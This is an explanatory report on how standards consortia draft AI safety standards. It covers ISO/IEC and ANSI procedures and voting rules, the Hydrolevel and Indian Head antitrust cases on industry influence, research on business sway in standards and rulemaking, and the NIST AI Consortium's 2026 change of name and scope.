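# Drafting AI Safety Standards by Consortium: Membership, Public Comment, Industry Influence and Accountability

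## What a standards consortium is and how it drafts a standard

A standards consortium is a group of organisations that drafts technical standards under its own membership agreement, outside the formal national and international standards bodies. Such groups became common in the computer industry during the 1980s. Companies, government agencies, universities and civil society organisations now use them to write AI standards that cover how to test a system and when a developer may release it.

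A standard is a published document that sets out agreed requirements, test methods or guidance. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2016) defines standards broadly in Circular A-119, which instructs US federal agencies on their use. The definition includes test methods, sampling procedures, terminology and management practices, but excludes professional rules of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics. A company's own statement of AI principles would probably not qualify under this definition.

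An evaluation standard sets out how to test an AI system and report the results. For example, it might specify which prompts testers send to a chatbot, how they decide whether an answer contains harmful instructions, and how they calculate the rate of such answers. A deployment standard sets out what a developer or user must do before and during a system's use. It might require a developer to run the chatbot test before every release, hold back any model whose rate exceeds a limit, and log incidents after release.

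OMB tells agencies that standards for measurement and testing ordinarily need less scrutiny than others if they are mainly empirical. That advice doesn't suit the chatbot test well. Counting answers is empirical, but deciding which answers are harmful and which prompts resemble real use takes judgment, and a firm whose product will be tested has a stake in both decisions.

Consortia are easily confused with formal standards bodies, trade associations and regulators. A formal standards body has official recognition at national, European or international level. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are international examples, and their members are national standards bodies. The ISO/IEC Directives (2026), which govern their technical work, give each country one vote in their joint committees, so a company takes part through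 its national body. In a consortium, the company is usually a member and votes in its own name. A trade association also has companies as members, but it exists mainly to represent an industry to governments and customers, though it may also write standards. A regulator is a public authority that makes binding rules under powers from a legislature.

Neither a consortium nor ISO can compel anyone to follow its standards. A standard gains force when a regulator cites it in a rule, a government buyer writes it into a tender or a customer puts it in a contract. In the European Union, harmonised standards also have a legal effect of their own.

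Firms that could work through formal bodies often choose consortia for speed. Updegrove (2014), in *Response of Andrew Updegrove to Request for Comments*, told OMB that consortia appeared in the early 1980s partly because computer products had short lives and formal bodies were very slow, since they had to record every objection and resolve it in writing. Updegrove, a Boston lawyer, was an interested party, having by then represented more than 100 standards organisations, most of them consortia. Updegrove also conceded that formal bodies had since become much faster in information technology.

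A consortium also appeals to its founders because they can settle its scope before anyone else joins, whereas the proposer of an ISO standard needs the votes of other countries to begin. Under the ISO/IEC patent rules, the holder of a patent that a standard requires states that it is willing to negotiate licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and the parties then negotiate outside the committee. A consortium can write stronger commitments into its membership agreement, including free licences, and a firm knows those terms before it joins.

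Consortia are also funded differently from formal standards bodies. Many formal bodies earn part of their income by selling standards. Consortia almost always publish theirs for free, as Updegrove pointed out, and nearly all charge a fee to take part in the drafting.

### From proposal to revision

Drafting usually runs through a proposal, a working group draft, member review, public comment, comment resolution, a ballot, a possible appeal, publication and later revision. Consortia choose which of these steps to keep. ISO and IEC are a useful reference point because they publish detailed rules for their own process. In a letter to its members and committees, ISO (2026) set 5 October 2026 as the date the current edition of these rules would take effect. That edition replaces, among other things, the separate supplement for JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology.

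The proposer has most control over the text at the proposal stage. In a consortium, the proposer is typically a member or the governing board, and the board decides whether work starts. At ISO and IEC, a national body, another committee or certain partner organisations can propose a standard. The proposer nominates a project leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. The committee's P-members then have eight to twelve weeks to vote on the proposal. P-members are the participating countries that have agreed to vote on the committee's drafts and contribute to its meetings. Two thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must nominate experts to do the work.

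The working group then writes the draft, and only its members can change the wording at this stage. ISO and IEC admit only registered experts and guests, whom the group's convenor may invite to at most two meetings. Countries appoint most of the experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity. That rule loosens their ties to a government or national body but not to an employer. Reporters may not attend the meetings, and participants may not comment publicly on positions that others took there.

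Member review opens the draft to the rest of the organisation. Members of a consortium propose changes, and the working group decides which to make. At ISO and IEC, the draft at this stage is called a "committee draft". The countries on the committee have eight to sixteen weeks to comment on it, and the committee must respond to every comment. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not have to be unanimous. The committee's leaders must hear sustained opposition and try in good faith to resolve it, but they may record it and proceed. If they doubt that there is consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle the matter. The chair may skip this stage if the working group already agrees.

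Public comment lets outsiders object to a draft and propose new wording, though they cannot change the text themselves. Each consortium's rules determine whether it holds a comment period and for how long. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2025) requires the developers it accredits to announce drafts in its publication *Standards Action* and invite comments. ISO and IEC instead send an "enquiry draft" to all national bodies, including those that never joined the committee, for a twelve-week vote. Under this process, a charity or university with an objection has to persuade its national body to raise it.

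During comment resolution, the ISO or IEC working group that drafted the text reviews the comments and prepares a revised version, and the chair decides what happens next. The committee's secretariat must send the national bodies a report that reproduces each comment with the secretariat's observation beside it. ANSI's rules do more for individual objectors. The developer must tell each objector in writing how it handled the objection and why, and must mention the right of appeal if the two sides still disagree. It must also send unresolved objections to the voting members, who may then change their votes, and reopen public comment on any substantive change. These written answers cause a large part of the delay that drove firms to consortia, but they also allow outsiders to find out why a proposal failed.

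Nobody can make technical changes during the final ballot. Countries have six weeks to vote on a final ISO or IEC draft, and the committee keeps any comments for the next review. In a consortium, the membership agreement determines who votes and what majority is needed.

An appeal can send a text back to its drafters to rewrite. At ISO and IEC, only national bodies can appeal, and they must do so within eight weeks of a decision. They may argue that a committee broke the rules or acted against the interests of trade, safety, health or the environment. Appeals over a draft must also raise a question of principle or a threat to the organisation's reputation. An appeal can go from the parent committee to the technical management board and then to the governing council. Work on the draft continues in the meantime, up to and including the final ballot. At ANSI, any directly and materially interested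 party harmed by a procedural decision can appeal. Updegrove believed that few consortia had a formal appeals process.

At publication, staff correct confirmed errors but do not change the substance. A revision returns the text to a working group. ISO/IEC committees can start a revision whenever they consider a change necessary, and must review a first edition within five years. After that, they can confirm a standard for up to twelve years at a time. These intervals suit products that change slowly, such as screw threads, better than chatbots, so an AI committee would have to start revisions early.

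On the formal route, the proposal ballot, committee consultation, enquiry vote and final vote take a total of 38 weeks at their default lengths, not counting the time needed to draft the text and answer comments. A project lapses automatically if it does not reach the final ballot within 36 months, unless it receives a single extension of up to a year. For urgent needs, a committee can issue a Publicly Available Specification, which requires only a simple majority of P-members and expires after at most six years unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

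### A chatbot test at an ISO ballot

Suppose a national body proposes the test of harmful chatbot answers to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international standards subcommittee for artificial intelligence, and the working group's finished draft goes to a vote. ISO/IEC apply the same two conditions at the enquiry vote and the final vote. At least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members (P-members) must be in favour, and no more than one quarter of all votes cast may be against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count.

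If 25 P-members vote on a draft, 20 for and 5 against, it passes with 80 per cent in favour and 20 per cent against. If the vote is 18 to 7, the draft fails. The 72 per cent in favour is above the required two thirds, but the 28 per cent against is more than the permitted quarter.

When all the voters are P-members, the limit on negative votes therefore decides the result, since a draft that meets it has at least 75 per cent support. The two-thirds condition matters when other countries vote too. Suppose a second draft gets the same 20 to 5 total as the one that passed, but only 12 of the voters are P-members, with 7 in favour and 5 against, and the other 13 countries all vote in favour. The second draft fails because only 58 per cent of the P-members' votes are favourable.

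A small change in how one country votes can also reverse a result. If one of the seven opponents in the 18 to 7 vote abstains, the draft passes 18 to 6, because exactly a quarter of the votes are against it. The draft also passes if one opponent votes no without giving technical reasons. Delegations that object to an AI test on ethical or political grounds therefore have to express their objection as a technical comment for their vote to count.

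A consortium that has already written such a test can instead bring it to SC 42 through the adoption procedure in the 2026 Directives, which according to ISO replaces the older "fast-track" and similar routes. The consortium must first become a Recognized Submitter, which requires a two-thirds vote of the committee's P-members. That status lasts two years, with extensions of five years. The consortium then submits its finished document. After a four-week ballot on whether to begin the procedure, countries vote on the document under the two conditions above.

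Under the adoption procedure, national bodies can still reject the text but lose most of their power to amend it, so the consortium's own earlier drafting stages matter much more. If national bodies approve the document but their comments call for immediate changes, the procedure ends. The text can then go through ordinary drafting only if the consortium agreed to that when it submitted the document. The consortium may withdraw the document at any time before publication and may handle later maintenance itself. It also keeps the copyright in its original version.

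### The yardsticks for a fair process

The World Trade Organization (WTO) supplies the most widely used test of an international standard. Its committee on technical barriers to trade adopted six principles in 2000, and OMB reprints them in full in Circular A-119:

- Transparency requires early notice of new work, access to drafts and enough time for written comments.
- Openness means that relevant bodies from all WTO members can join without discrimination and take part at every stage.
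- Impartiality and consensus rule out favour to particular suppliers, countries or regions, and call for procedures that try to reconcile conflicting arguments.
- Effectiveness and relevance mean that a standard responds to regulatory and market needs and to scientific developments, without distorting competition or stifling innovation.
- Coherence requires bodies to avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
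- The development dimension calls for practical help so that developing countries can take part.

JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* presents the drafting rules as a way to safeguard these principles. The rules deal mainly with fairness between countries and do not limit the share of seats that companies may hold. The American criteria deal more directly with the mix of interests among participants. OMB defines a voluntary consensus standards body by five attributes, and ANSI's Essential Requirements turn much the same five into working rules.

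| Attribute | OMB, Circular A-119 | ANSI, Essential Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties have meaningful opportunities to take part, without discrimination and under transparent procedures | All directly and materially interested parties may take part; no undue financial barriers; voting rights do not depend on membership of any organisation |
| Balance | A broad range of parties is involved and no single interest dominates decisions | Historically, no interest category has more than one third of the seats for a safety-related standard, or a majority for any other |
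| Due process | Public procedures, adequate notice, time to review drafts, access to others' objections and an impartial way to resolve conflicts | Interested parties may state a position, have it considered and appeal; objectors receive written reasons |
| Appeal | An impartial process for procedural appeals | An impartial and readily available process; any fee must be reasonable, with a way to request a waiver |
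| Consensus | General agreement, not necessarily unanimity, after fair and open consideration of comments | Documented evidence, including a vote; in ANSI's example a majority of members vote and two thirds of those voting approve |

Under the ANSI balance rule, AI developers who form one interest category could hold up to ten seats on a committee of 30 that writes a safety-related standard, and up to fifteen for any other standard. Their limit would therefore depend on whether the committee classed its chatbot test as safety-related. These limits are not absolute, because ANSI can approve a different formula, and a committee that lacks balance must seek out missing interests but need not wait for them to join. Nobody tests for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing.

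Updegrove argued that all five attributes fit consortia poorly. Membership fees are hard to reconcile with openness, live debate leaves no written answer to each objection, and appeals take weeks or months. As for balance, Updegrove argued that non-technical members would have little to do in a consortium's working groups and would be almost impossible to recruit. But Updegrove accepted that ANSI's criteria might make good sense for safety and health standards. This weakens the case for exempting AI safety consortia from them, because these consortia's drafts contain judgements about acceptable harm as well as technical detail.

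None of these yardsticks automatically binds a consortium. The ANSI requirements bind a developer that seeks accreditation and wants to call its text an American National Standard. In February, ANSI (2026) told accredited developers that the 2025 edition of the requirements remained in effect unchanged, and asked each to confirm its compliance by 9 March. The requirements also apply to public bodies that want the label. Under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), the ANSI requirements take precedence when the institute's Information Technology Laboratory develops such a standard. A consortium can also write similar safeguards into its own rules. AARST's *Standards Development Policies and Procedures* (2026), which governs a consortium on radon standards, includes articles on openness, comments and objections,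 and appeals.

Circular A-119 directs federal agencies but creates no rights enforceable in court. Agencies must generally prefer voluntary consensus standards to standards the government writes for itself. They may still use a consortium's text that lacks the five attributes, for instance where no suitable consensus standard exists. When agencies choose a standard, OMB asks them to consider how far the drafting body met the five attributes and whether its fees kept out small firms, public interest groups or the general public. The circular therefore influences consortia indirectly, through the prospect of government use. Standards bodies and their advisers also helped shape the test. OMB's 2014 draft called for opportunities to participate "at all stages", but OMB deleted the phrase after many commenters objected to the burden.

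The WTO principles apply to a consortium if an international standards body delegates work to it, or if it wants governments to treat its text as an international standard. That status is valuable because WTO members must normally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. The WTO keeps no list of the bodies that qualify, and OMB accepts that any voluntary consensus standard may count as international if its drafters followed the principles. The International Trade Centre's article *International standards* contains the stricter view that consortium standards may be fine for some needs, but that only standards made under the WTO principles should be considered where broad interests are at stake.

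American competition law offers a more concrete reason to comply. Rivals who agree on a standard risk being sued for conspiring against competitors, and some agreements are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without weighing their benefits. A 2004 statute shields standards development organisations from per se liability for their standards work, but it defines them as organisations whose procedures provide for openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. Competition Policy International (2019) described a dispute over that definition involving AMTSO, a group that sets standards for testing anti-malware software. NSS Labs, a testing company, had sued AMTSO and some of its members, including the security firm Symantec. The defence invoked the statute and asked the court to dismiss the per se claims. The US Department of Justice intervened in June 2019 to oppose dismissal,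 arguing that whether AMTSO met the definition was a question of fact still to be decided. An AI consortium in which developers agree on how to test their own products could face the same question.

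## How large firms have influenced standards bodies before AI

Large firms influenced technical standards long before AI standards existed, mostly within the rules. They supplied more of the people, did more of the drafting and stayed until the end of the process. Two disputes in which firms went further reached the US Supreme Court in the 1980s, one over boilers and the other over electrical conduit. Researchers have also measured how business affects internet standards, mobile telephone standards and the rules US agencies make.

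### Routes of influence

The simplest advantage large firms have is the number of people they can send. A firm that pays ten engineers to join a working group can follow every clause and propose new text between meetings, while a charity that sends one person has to choose which clauses to contest. Head counts matter enough that people now dispute the make-up of the European AI committee.

Chairs and editors have more influence than other members, even if they have no extra vote. The chair runs the meetings and judges when there is consensus. The editor puts what was discussed into writing, and tired members often accept the editor's wording. Both jobs take a lot of time that the standards body usually doesn't pay for, so they suit people whose employers will pay for it.

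A firm that helps set a project's scope can settle some arguments before most participants join. If the founders of a consortium limit a chatbot test to single questions and answers, the test cannot measure harm that builds up over a long conversation. A commenter who raises the problem will hear that it is out of scope. This is probably the hardest kind of influence to detect, because the published standard does not show what the founders left out.

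Some bodies give a vote to every member who attends a meeting. A firm can pay for its employees and business partners to join, attend and vote the way it wants. A balance rule makes this harder on a committee, because the recruits should all count towards the same interest category. But this depends on classifying them correctly, and a sales agent can look like an independent business.

Influence over a standard continues after publication, because users ask what its clauses mean and whoever answers can widen or narrow them without a ballot. For example, a developer might ask whether it may run the chatbot test with the safety filter on. The answer could change the reported rate of harmful replies more than anything in the standard's text.

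A rich participant can also outlast the others. Drafting can take years, and a small firm or charity that can afford only one year of meetings will miss comment resolution. If only its larger opponents remain by then, they can get the text they want without having to win the argument.

### The boiler code: ASME v. Hydrolevel

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes more than 400 codes and standards. At the time of the Hydrolevel case, more than 10,000 volunteers drafted and interpreted them, officially as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers. Governments had written many of the codes into law. By 1984, 46 US states and all ten Canadian provinces had made the boiler code law, according to *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, a Texas A&M University teaching case for engineers.

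A boiler that runs dry can explode. The code required a device that cut off the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, which is mounted on the outside of the boiler and shows the water level. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had led the market in these devices for about fifty years and sold most of the float-operated ones. Hydrolevel, a newcomer, sold an electric probe. Boiling water surges and bubbles, so the probe sometimes lost contact with the water while the level was still safe. Hydrolevel added a delay of 60 to 90 seconds to prevent needless shutdowns. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought M&M's float devices for years, decided to switch to the probe.

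The federal appeals court ruling, *Hydrolevel Corporation v. the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (Second Circuit, 1981), describes M&M's response. John James, a vice-president of M&M, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive of Hartford Steam Boiler, the country's leading boiler insurer. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011) reports that Hartford's owner acquired M&M soon afterwards.

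James and Hardin drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off could include a time delay, and worded it to get the answer no. M&M's head of sales signed it. ASME's staff secretary could not answer with a form letter and passed the inquiry to Hardin, who chaired the relevant subcommittee. ASME's procedure allowed a chairman to reply without review if he treated the reply as an "unofficial communication", and Hardin did so. On 29 April 1971 the secretary sent Hardin's answer, which warned that a time delay would leave "no positive assurance" against a dangerous fall in the water level.

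The answer was misleading, because if the probe is placed high enough, the fuel stops before the water reaches the minimum, even with the delay. M&M nevertheless copied the letter into a booklet for its sales staff, "The Opposition—Who They Are, How to Beat Them", and told them that a time delay violated the code.

Hydrolevel learned of the letter from a former customer in January 1972 and complained to ASME in March. By then James had succeeded Hardin as chairman of the subcommittee. James stepped down from the chair while the members discussed the complaint, and they voted to confirm the first half of Hardin's answer. The full boiler committee went further, and in June ASME told Hydrolevel that the code did not prohibit time delays. According to Texas A&M University, James helped draft a critical passage of that reply. By then the original letter had circulated for more than thirteen months,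 and many customers still believed it afterward.

ASME's Professional Practice Committee investigated after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the matter in 1974, and concluded that everyone had acted properly. The committee had not discovered that James helped to write the inquiry. James admitted this to a Senate subcommittee in March 1975, along with destroying his correspondence with Hardin. Hydrolevel sued that August. In early 1979 it sold everything it owned, except the lawsuit, for $86,000.

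M&M settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000, which left ASME to stand trial alone. A jury found that Hydrolevel had lost $3.3 million. American antitrust law awards successful private claimants three times their loss, so the judge subtracted the $800,000 in settlements and tripled the remainder, which left ASME owing $7.5 million.

On appeal, the main question was whether ASME should be liable for a scheme from which it gained nothing. Its lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that James and Hardin were not working for the society when they joined the conspiracy. Hydrolevel relied on "apparent authority", the doctrine that an organisation is liable for an agent it has led outsiders to trust, even if the agent acts without permission and for his own ends. In May 1982 the Court upheld ASME's liability by six votes to three. The law review comment *Nonprofit Associations Are Subject to Antitrust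 Liability* identified this as the first case in which the Court applied the doctrine to antitrust.

The practical reason for the rule was deterrence. The Second Circuit had argued that ASME would supervise its officials more carefully if it had to pay for their misconduct, and that it should never have let one person rule without review on a competitor's product. The appeals court had also ordered a new trial on the sum. That jury set the loss at $1.1 million, which the law tripled to $3.3 million, and with legal fees still in dispute the case ended in a settlement of $4.75 million. (Hoke gives the judgment as $4.5 million.)

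ASME then changed its procedures much as the appeals court would have wanted. It required at least five people to review each interpretation, up from two. It began publishing its replies to non-standard inquiries and added a notice to its letterhead that recipients could appeal. It also required staff and volunteers to sign a pledge to follow conflict-of-interest guidelines. The additional reviewers and published replies probably matter most, because the pledge depends on honesty and James had concealed his part for four years.

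### The electrical code: Allied Tube v. Indian Head

The steel conduit industry needed only memberships, not a committee post like Hardin's, to influence the National Fire Protection Association. The association, a private body with more than 31,500 members, publishes the National Electrical Code and revises it every three years. Many state and local governments adopt the code with little or no change. Testing laboratories normally won't certify a product that doesn't meet the code, and many insurers won't cover a building that doesn't.

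Conduit is the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors. Nearly all of it was steel until 1980, when Indian Head began offering a plastic version that it described as cheaper to install, more flexible and less prone to short circuits. There were scientific grounds for concern that the plastic might give off toxic fumes during fires in tall buildings. Even so, one of the association's expert panels approved Indian Head's proposal to add plastic conduit to the 1981 code. The proposal then needed a simple majority of the members present at the 1980 annual meeting.

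According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, met with other steel firms and agreed to pack the meeting. The group recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied alone recruited 155, including employees of two divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. The group spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, or at least $430 per recruit. Its leaders told the recruits where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them how to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal.

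The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, only 164 other members opposed it. Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which refused to overturn the result, reasoning that the steel group had got round the rules without breaking them.

Indian Head sued in October 1981. The jury agreed that Allied had broken none of the association's rules, and accepted that Allied acted at least partly because it genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe. It still found that Allied had subverted the consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. The jury awarded $3.8 million for lost profits, which was tripled to $11.4 million. The award covered only the harm that exclusion from the code itself caused in the market, not the harm that followed from governments adopting the code.

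The trial judge set the verdict aside. Under the *Noerr* doctrine, competitors who jointly lobby the government to restrict trade are immune from antitrust claims, and the judge thought this applied because the association resembled a legislature. An appeals court disagreed, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled for Indian Head by seven votes to two. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that no government had given the association official authority, and that people with a financial interest in restricting competition helped make its decisions. He added that competitors may set standards together only on the understanding that they will do so in a nonpartisan way that benefits competition.

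The Court held only that an economically interested party that exercises decision-making power in a private association of market participants has no *Noerr* immunity for the effect the resulting standard has of its own force. It declined to lay down general rules on when packing a meeting is illegal, but it said that following the association's rules does not by itself make such conduct lawful, because those rules may lack safeguards to keep interested members from biasing the result. The ruling also left Allied free to lobby governments directly.

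The jury's finding on motive is especially relevant to safety standards because a firm can sincerely believe that a rival's product is dangerous, have some evidence, and still be liable for how it kept the product out of the standard.

### What competition law allows and forbids

After *Hydrolevel*, a standards body risked paying triple damages for its volunteers' misconduct. Congress reduced that risk in 2004 with the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act. Congress found that such bodies do not stand to gain from antitrust violations, have little money to defend lawsuits and might cut back their work without relief (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*).

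The Act rules out automatic condemnation of a standards body's conduct and limits how much the body can lose in a lawsuit. The body may notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of a project within 90 days of starting it. If it does, the government publishes a notice, and claimants can recover only their actual loss, plus interest and costs, for conduct the notice covers. A standards body that wins can recover its legal costs if the claim was frivolous or in bad faith. The protection also covers interpreting a standard and using it to check whether products conform. With damages limited to actual loss, ASME could have faced an award of $1.1 million after the second trial, before interest and costs, instead of $3.3 million.

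The Act does not extend this protection to the companies that take part in standards bodies. In its summary of the Act, the FTC noted that a "standards development organization" does not include its participants. The U.S. Code also preserves the full liability of a participant who is not a full-time employee of the standards body and works for a business likely to benefit directly from the standard. James fits that description, and so would an AI developer's engineer on a committee that writes tests for the developer's own models. The law firm Venable (2004) reported significant criticism of the Act for leaving participants unprotected, but the exclusion seems sensible after *Hydrolevel* because M&M profited from the false interpretation.

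A consortium that lacks the five attributes in OMB's circular falls outside the 2004 provisions, but it may be able to use an older part of the same statute. That part covers joint ventures for purposes such as research and testing, and it does extend to the firms that take part. To limit damages, the venture has to give the authorities its members' names and report later changes in membership. The statute excludes most agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products. Joint research into how to measure harmful answers could therefore fit fairly well, but a deployment standard that obliged members to hold back a model above a set limit would not.

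Competitors who write a standard together still may not use the meetings to fix prices or divide up a market. They may not exchange information about costs, sales or profits unless the work on the standard reasonably requires it. They also may not write the standard to shut out a rival unless the benefit to competition outweighs the harm. Courts scrutinize joint enforcement of a standard more closely than agreement on its text, as the U.S. Supreme Court observed in Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head. AI developers therefore face less legal risk if they publish a shared test than if they agree not to deal with anyone who fails it. The frontier developers' plan for their own standards authority raises the question of joint enforcement.

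### What researchers have measured

Court cases record extreme conduct that somebody discovered and could afford to litigate, so we can't infer from them how much influence firms have in an ordinary year. Three quantitative studies, each from a different setting, give a better idea.

Simcoe (2012), in *Standard Setting Committees*, examined the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the standards on which the internet runs. Its output slowed between 1993 and 2003, as the internet changed from an academic network into a business. Simcoe used email addresses from working group discussions to estimate how far commercial participants outnumbered academic and other non-commercial ones, and compared proposals for official standards with documents from the same organisation that were not standards. A larger commercial presence was associated with longer delays for the standards but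 not for the other documents. This comparison is the study's main strength, because both kinds of document should have slowed down if commercial groups had simply taken on harder technical problems. Simcoe attributed the delay to conflict over who would profit from the chosen design.

Leiponen (2008), in *Competing Through Cooperation*, followed companies over several years in 3GPP, the international body that writes mobile telephone standards. Companies with more links to their peers through outside industry consortia went on to contribute more to changes in 3GPP's specifications. Firms used the consortia to discuss and align their positions before the official meetings. Because the companies that joined consortia may already have been the more active ones, Leiponen tracked the same firms over time instead of comparing members with non-members at one moment. The result suggests that an open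 and well-documented committee can still ratify agreements that a smaller group reached elsewhere.

Public comment can also favour business. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied public comment at US federal agencies, which must publish most draft rules and invite comments before they finish them. It analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001, and compared the changes commenters asked for with the differences between draft and final rules. Businesses sent more than half of the comments. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, and the effect grew with the business share of the comments. The study found no comparable influence for other commenters.

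It is less clear why business comments had more influence. They may have contained better evidence, in which case some of the changes improved the rules. Agencies may also have anticipated public interest groups' objections and addressed them in the draft, and a study that begins with the draft's publication would miss that influence. Either way, the right to comment did not give outsiders equal weight, even where the law required officials to consider their comments.

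### Why committees still need industry

Despite this influence, standards bodies have reason to include companies. The Second Circuit ruled against ASME but accepted that the society might have no alternative to staffing its committees with business people who had practical knowledge. Boiler engineers mostly work for firms that make, insure or use boilers. AI standards bodies probably depend on companies even more, since a developer's staff know how they trained an unreleased model and outsiders often don't. A test written without those staff could be impossible to run, or easy to pass for reasons its drafters never considered.

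Another reason to involve companies is that they are more likely to follow a voluntary standard that their own engineers helped to write and know they can carry out. Participation also shows which requirements firms consider too expensive. Those claims need checking, but it helps to hear them before the standard is published.

Companies also pay the salaries and travel costs of many of the volunteers who write standards. In its findings for the 2004 Act, Congress credited private standards with replacing thousands of separate government ones and saving the government the cost of developing its own. A public body that wanted the same expertise without relying on companies would have to hire experts at the salaries AI developers pay.

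Hoke, as general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, argued that people with a personal stake may ethically sit on a committee if it balances the interests concerned and everyone discloses their stake and negotiates in good faith. James and Hardin did not disclose their stakes or act in good faith. Allied's recruits openly destroyed the balance of the meeting. Hoke's conditions are reasonable, but a standards body can enforce only balance and disclosure, and only by checking for them.

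### How far the evidence carries over to AI safety

The two court cases are the closest in subject to AI safety standards. Both involved safety codes that governments, insurers and customers relied on, and experts who worked for firms with products at stake. They show that one official acting without review or one badly designed vote can distort a standard, but two cases are too few to establish how often this happens.

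Simcoe's finding may even reverse for AI safety standards. Internet companies wanted a common standard but fought over whose technology it would contain, which slowed the work. AI developers have less reason to fight over a safety test if they would all prefer an easy one. Their committee might therefore agree quickly, and a short drafting period would then be no evidence of a fair process. Where the firms do disagree, for instance over whether a test favours models that run only on the developer's own servers, conflict could slow the work again.

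Delay can also harm AI developers less than telephone makers. A telephone maker without a finished standard may be unable to sell telephones that work on other companies' networks, whereas an AI developer can usually release a model whether or not a safety standard exists, and may lose nothing by waiting. Outlasting the other participants is therefore a better strategy in AI safety than it was in telecoms.

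Leiponen's result probably applies to AI consortia with less adjustment, because it depends on firms belonging to several groups at once and using one to prepare for another, which the larger AI developers can easily do. The agency study is harder to apply because federal officials must consider public comments, and a court can strike down a rule if they ignore important ones. A consortium's drafters usually have no such duty, and many work for the companies whose comments they would be judging. Outsiders would probably have less influence there than at an agency, though the study did not test this.

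Antitrust law protects companies that a safety standard unfairly shuts out of a market, but not users harmed because a standard is too lenient. Hydrolevel and Indian Head could sue because a standard, or a false reading of one, had shut them out. American law lets people injured in their "business or property" by anti-competitive conduct recover triple damages. A chatbot test that unfairly fails a competitor's model could lead to the same kind of claim. If the test is so lenient that every developer passes, no competitor has lost a sale, and a user who receives dangerous advice from a certified chatbot would have to seek a remedy under other laws.

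## The NIST AI Consortium: membership by agreement with a government agency

The NIST AI Consortium is a group of companies, universities, nonprofits and public bodies that works on methods for measuring and testing AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, founded it in 2023 and still runs it. Each member signs a research agreement with NIST, which chooses the members, sets the programme and decides what to do with the results. Large firms therefore have less formal power here than they had in the boiler and electrical code disputes. The government has much more, and in 2026 it used that power to change the consortium's purpose.

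### From safety to innovation and adoption

NIST announced the body as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden issued an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), describes a broad programme focused on the most advanced models. Members were to develop guidelines for building and deploying AI safely, benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, and methods of red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). NIST promised the work would be "open and transparent".

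Organisations had 75 days to apply, and NIST received more than 600 letters of interest. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the consortium on 8 February 2024, it had more than 200 members. The first list from NIST (2024) included Amazon, Apple and Anthropic, as well as American University and, provisionally, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US trade union federation. Groups that specialise in AI risk also joined, including METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate advanced models, and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. NIST published statements from all three for the launch, which METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, called "a great step towards empirical risk-mitigation".

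NIST created the consortium to support the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. The consortium kept its own name until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it, invited new members and said the consortium would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI technology. By then more than 280 organisations had taken part. In the formal notice, NIST (2026) cited a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American AI leadership and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

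The number of areas in which NIST asks members to contribute expertise is a rough measure of the change. The founding notice listed 17, and the application page that NIST updated in October 2026 lists 11.

| Change since 2023 | Areas of expertise |
|---|---|
| Dropped | Safety; trustworthy AI; responsible AI; fairness; red teaming; human-AI teaming; socio-technical methods, which study people and technology together |
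| Kept | Data; measurement; governance; system design; deployment; testing and evaluation; explainability; workforce skills; psychometrics; economic analysis |
| Added | Security vulnerabilities |

The work probably changed less than these lists suggest. NIST kept a group on chemical and biological security, and another group still studies bias and susceptibility to attack. The application page also leaves out the promise of open and transparent work, but NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) still included it when the agency updated them in June 2025.

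On the October page, NIST also invites organisations to help build a measurement science for "super intelligence" (SI). It seems to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence" rather than for a new class of machine. In November, for instance, NIST (2026) released a draft "SI report" on attacks against machine learning systems and ways to limit the damage.

The consortium's achievements before its change of name are hard to judge. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. In its May announcement, NIST credited the consortium with laying a foundation for AI measurement but did not name any guideline or test that the members had finished. The members may have contributed to other NIST publications without public credit. NIST later said it expected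 activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, so the work had probably slowed or stopped.

### How an organisation joins

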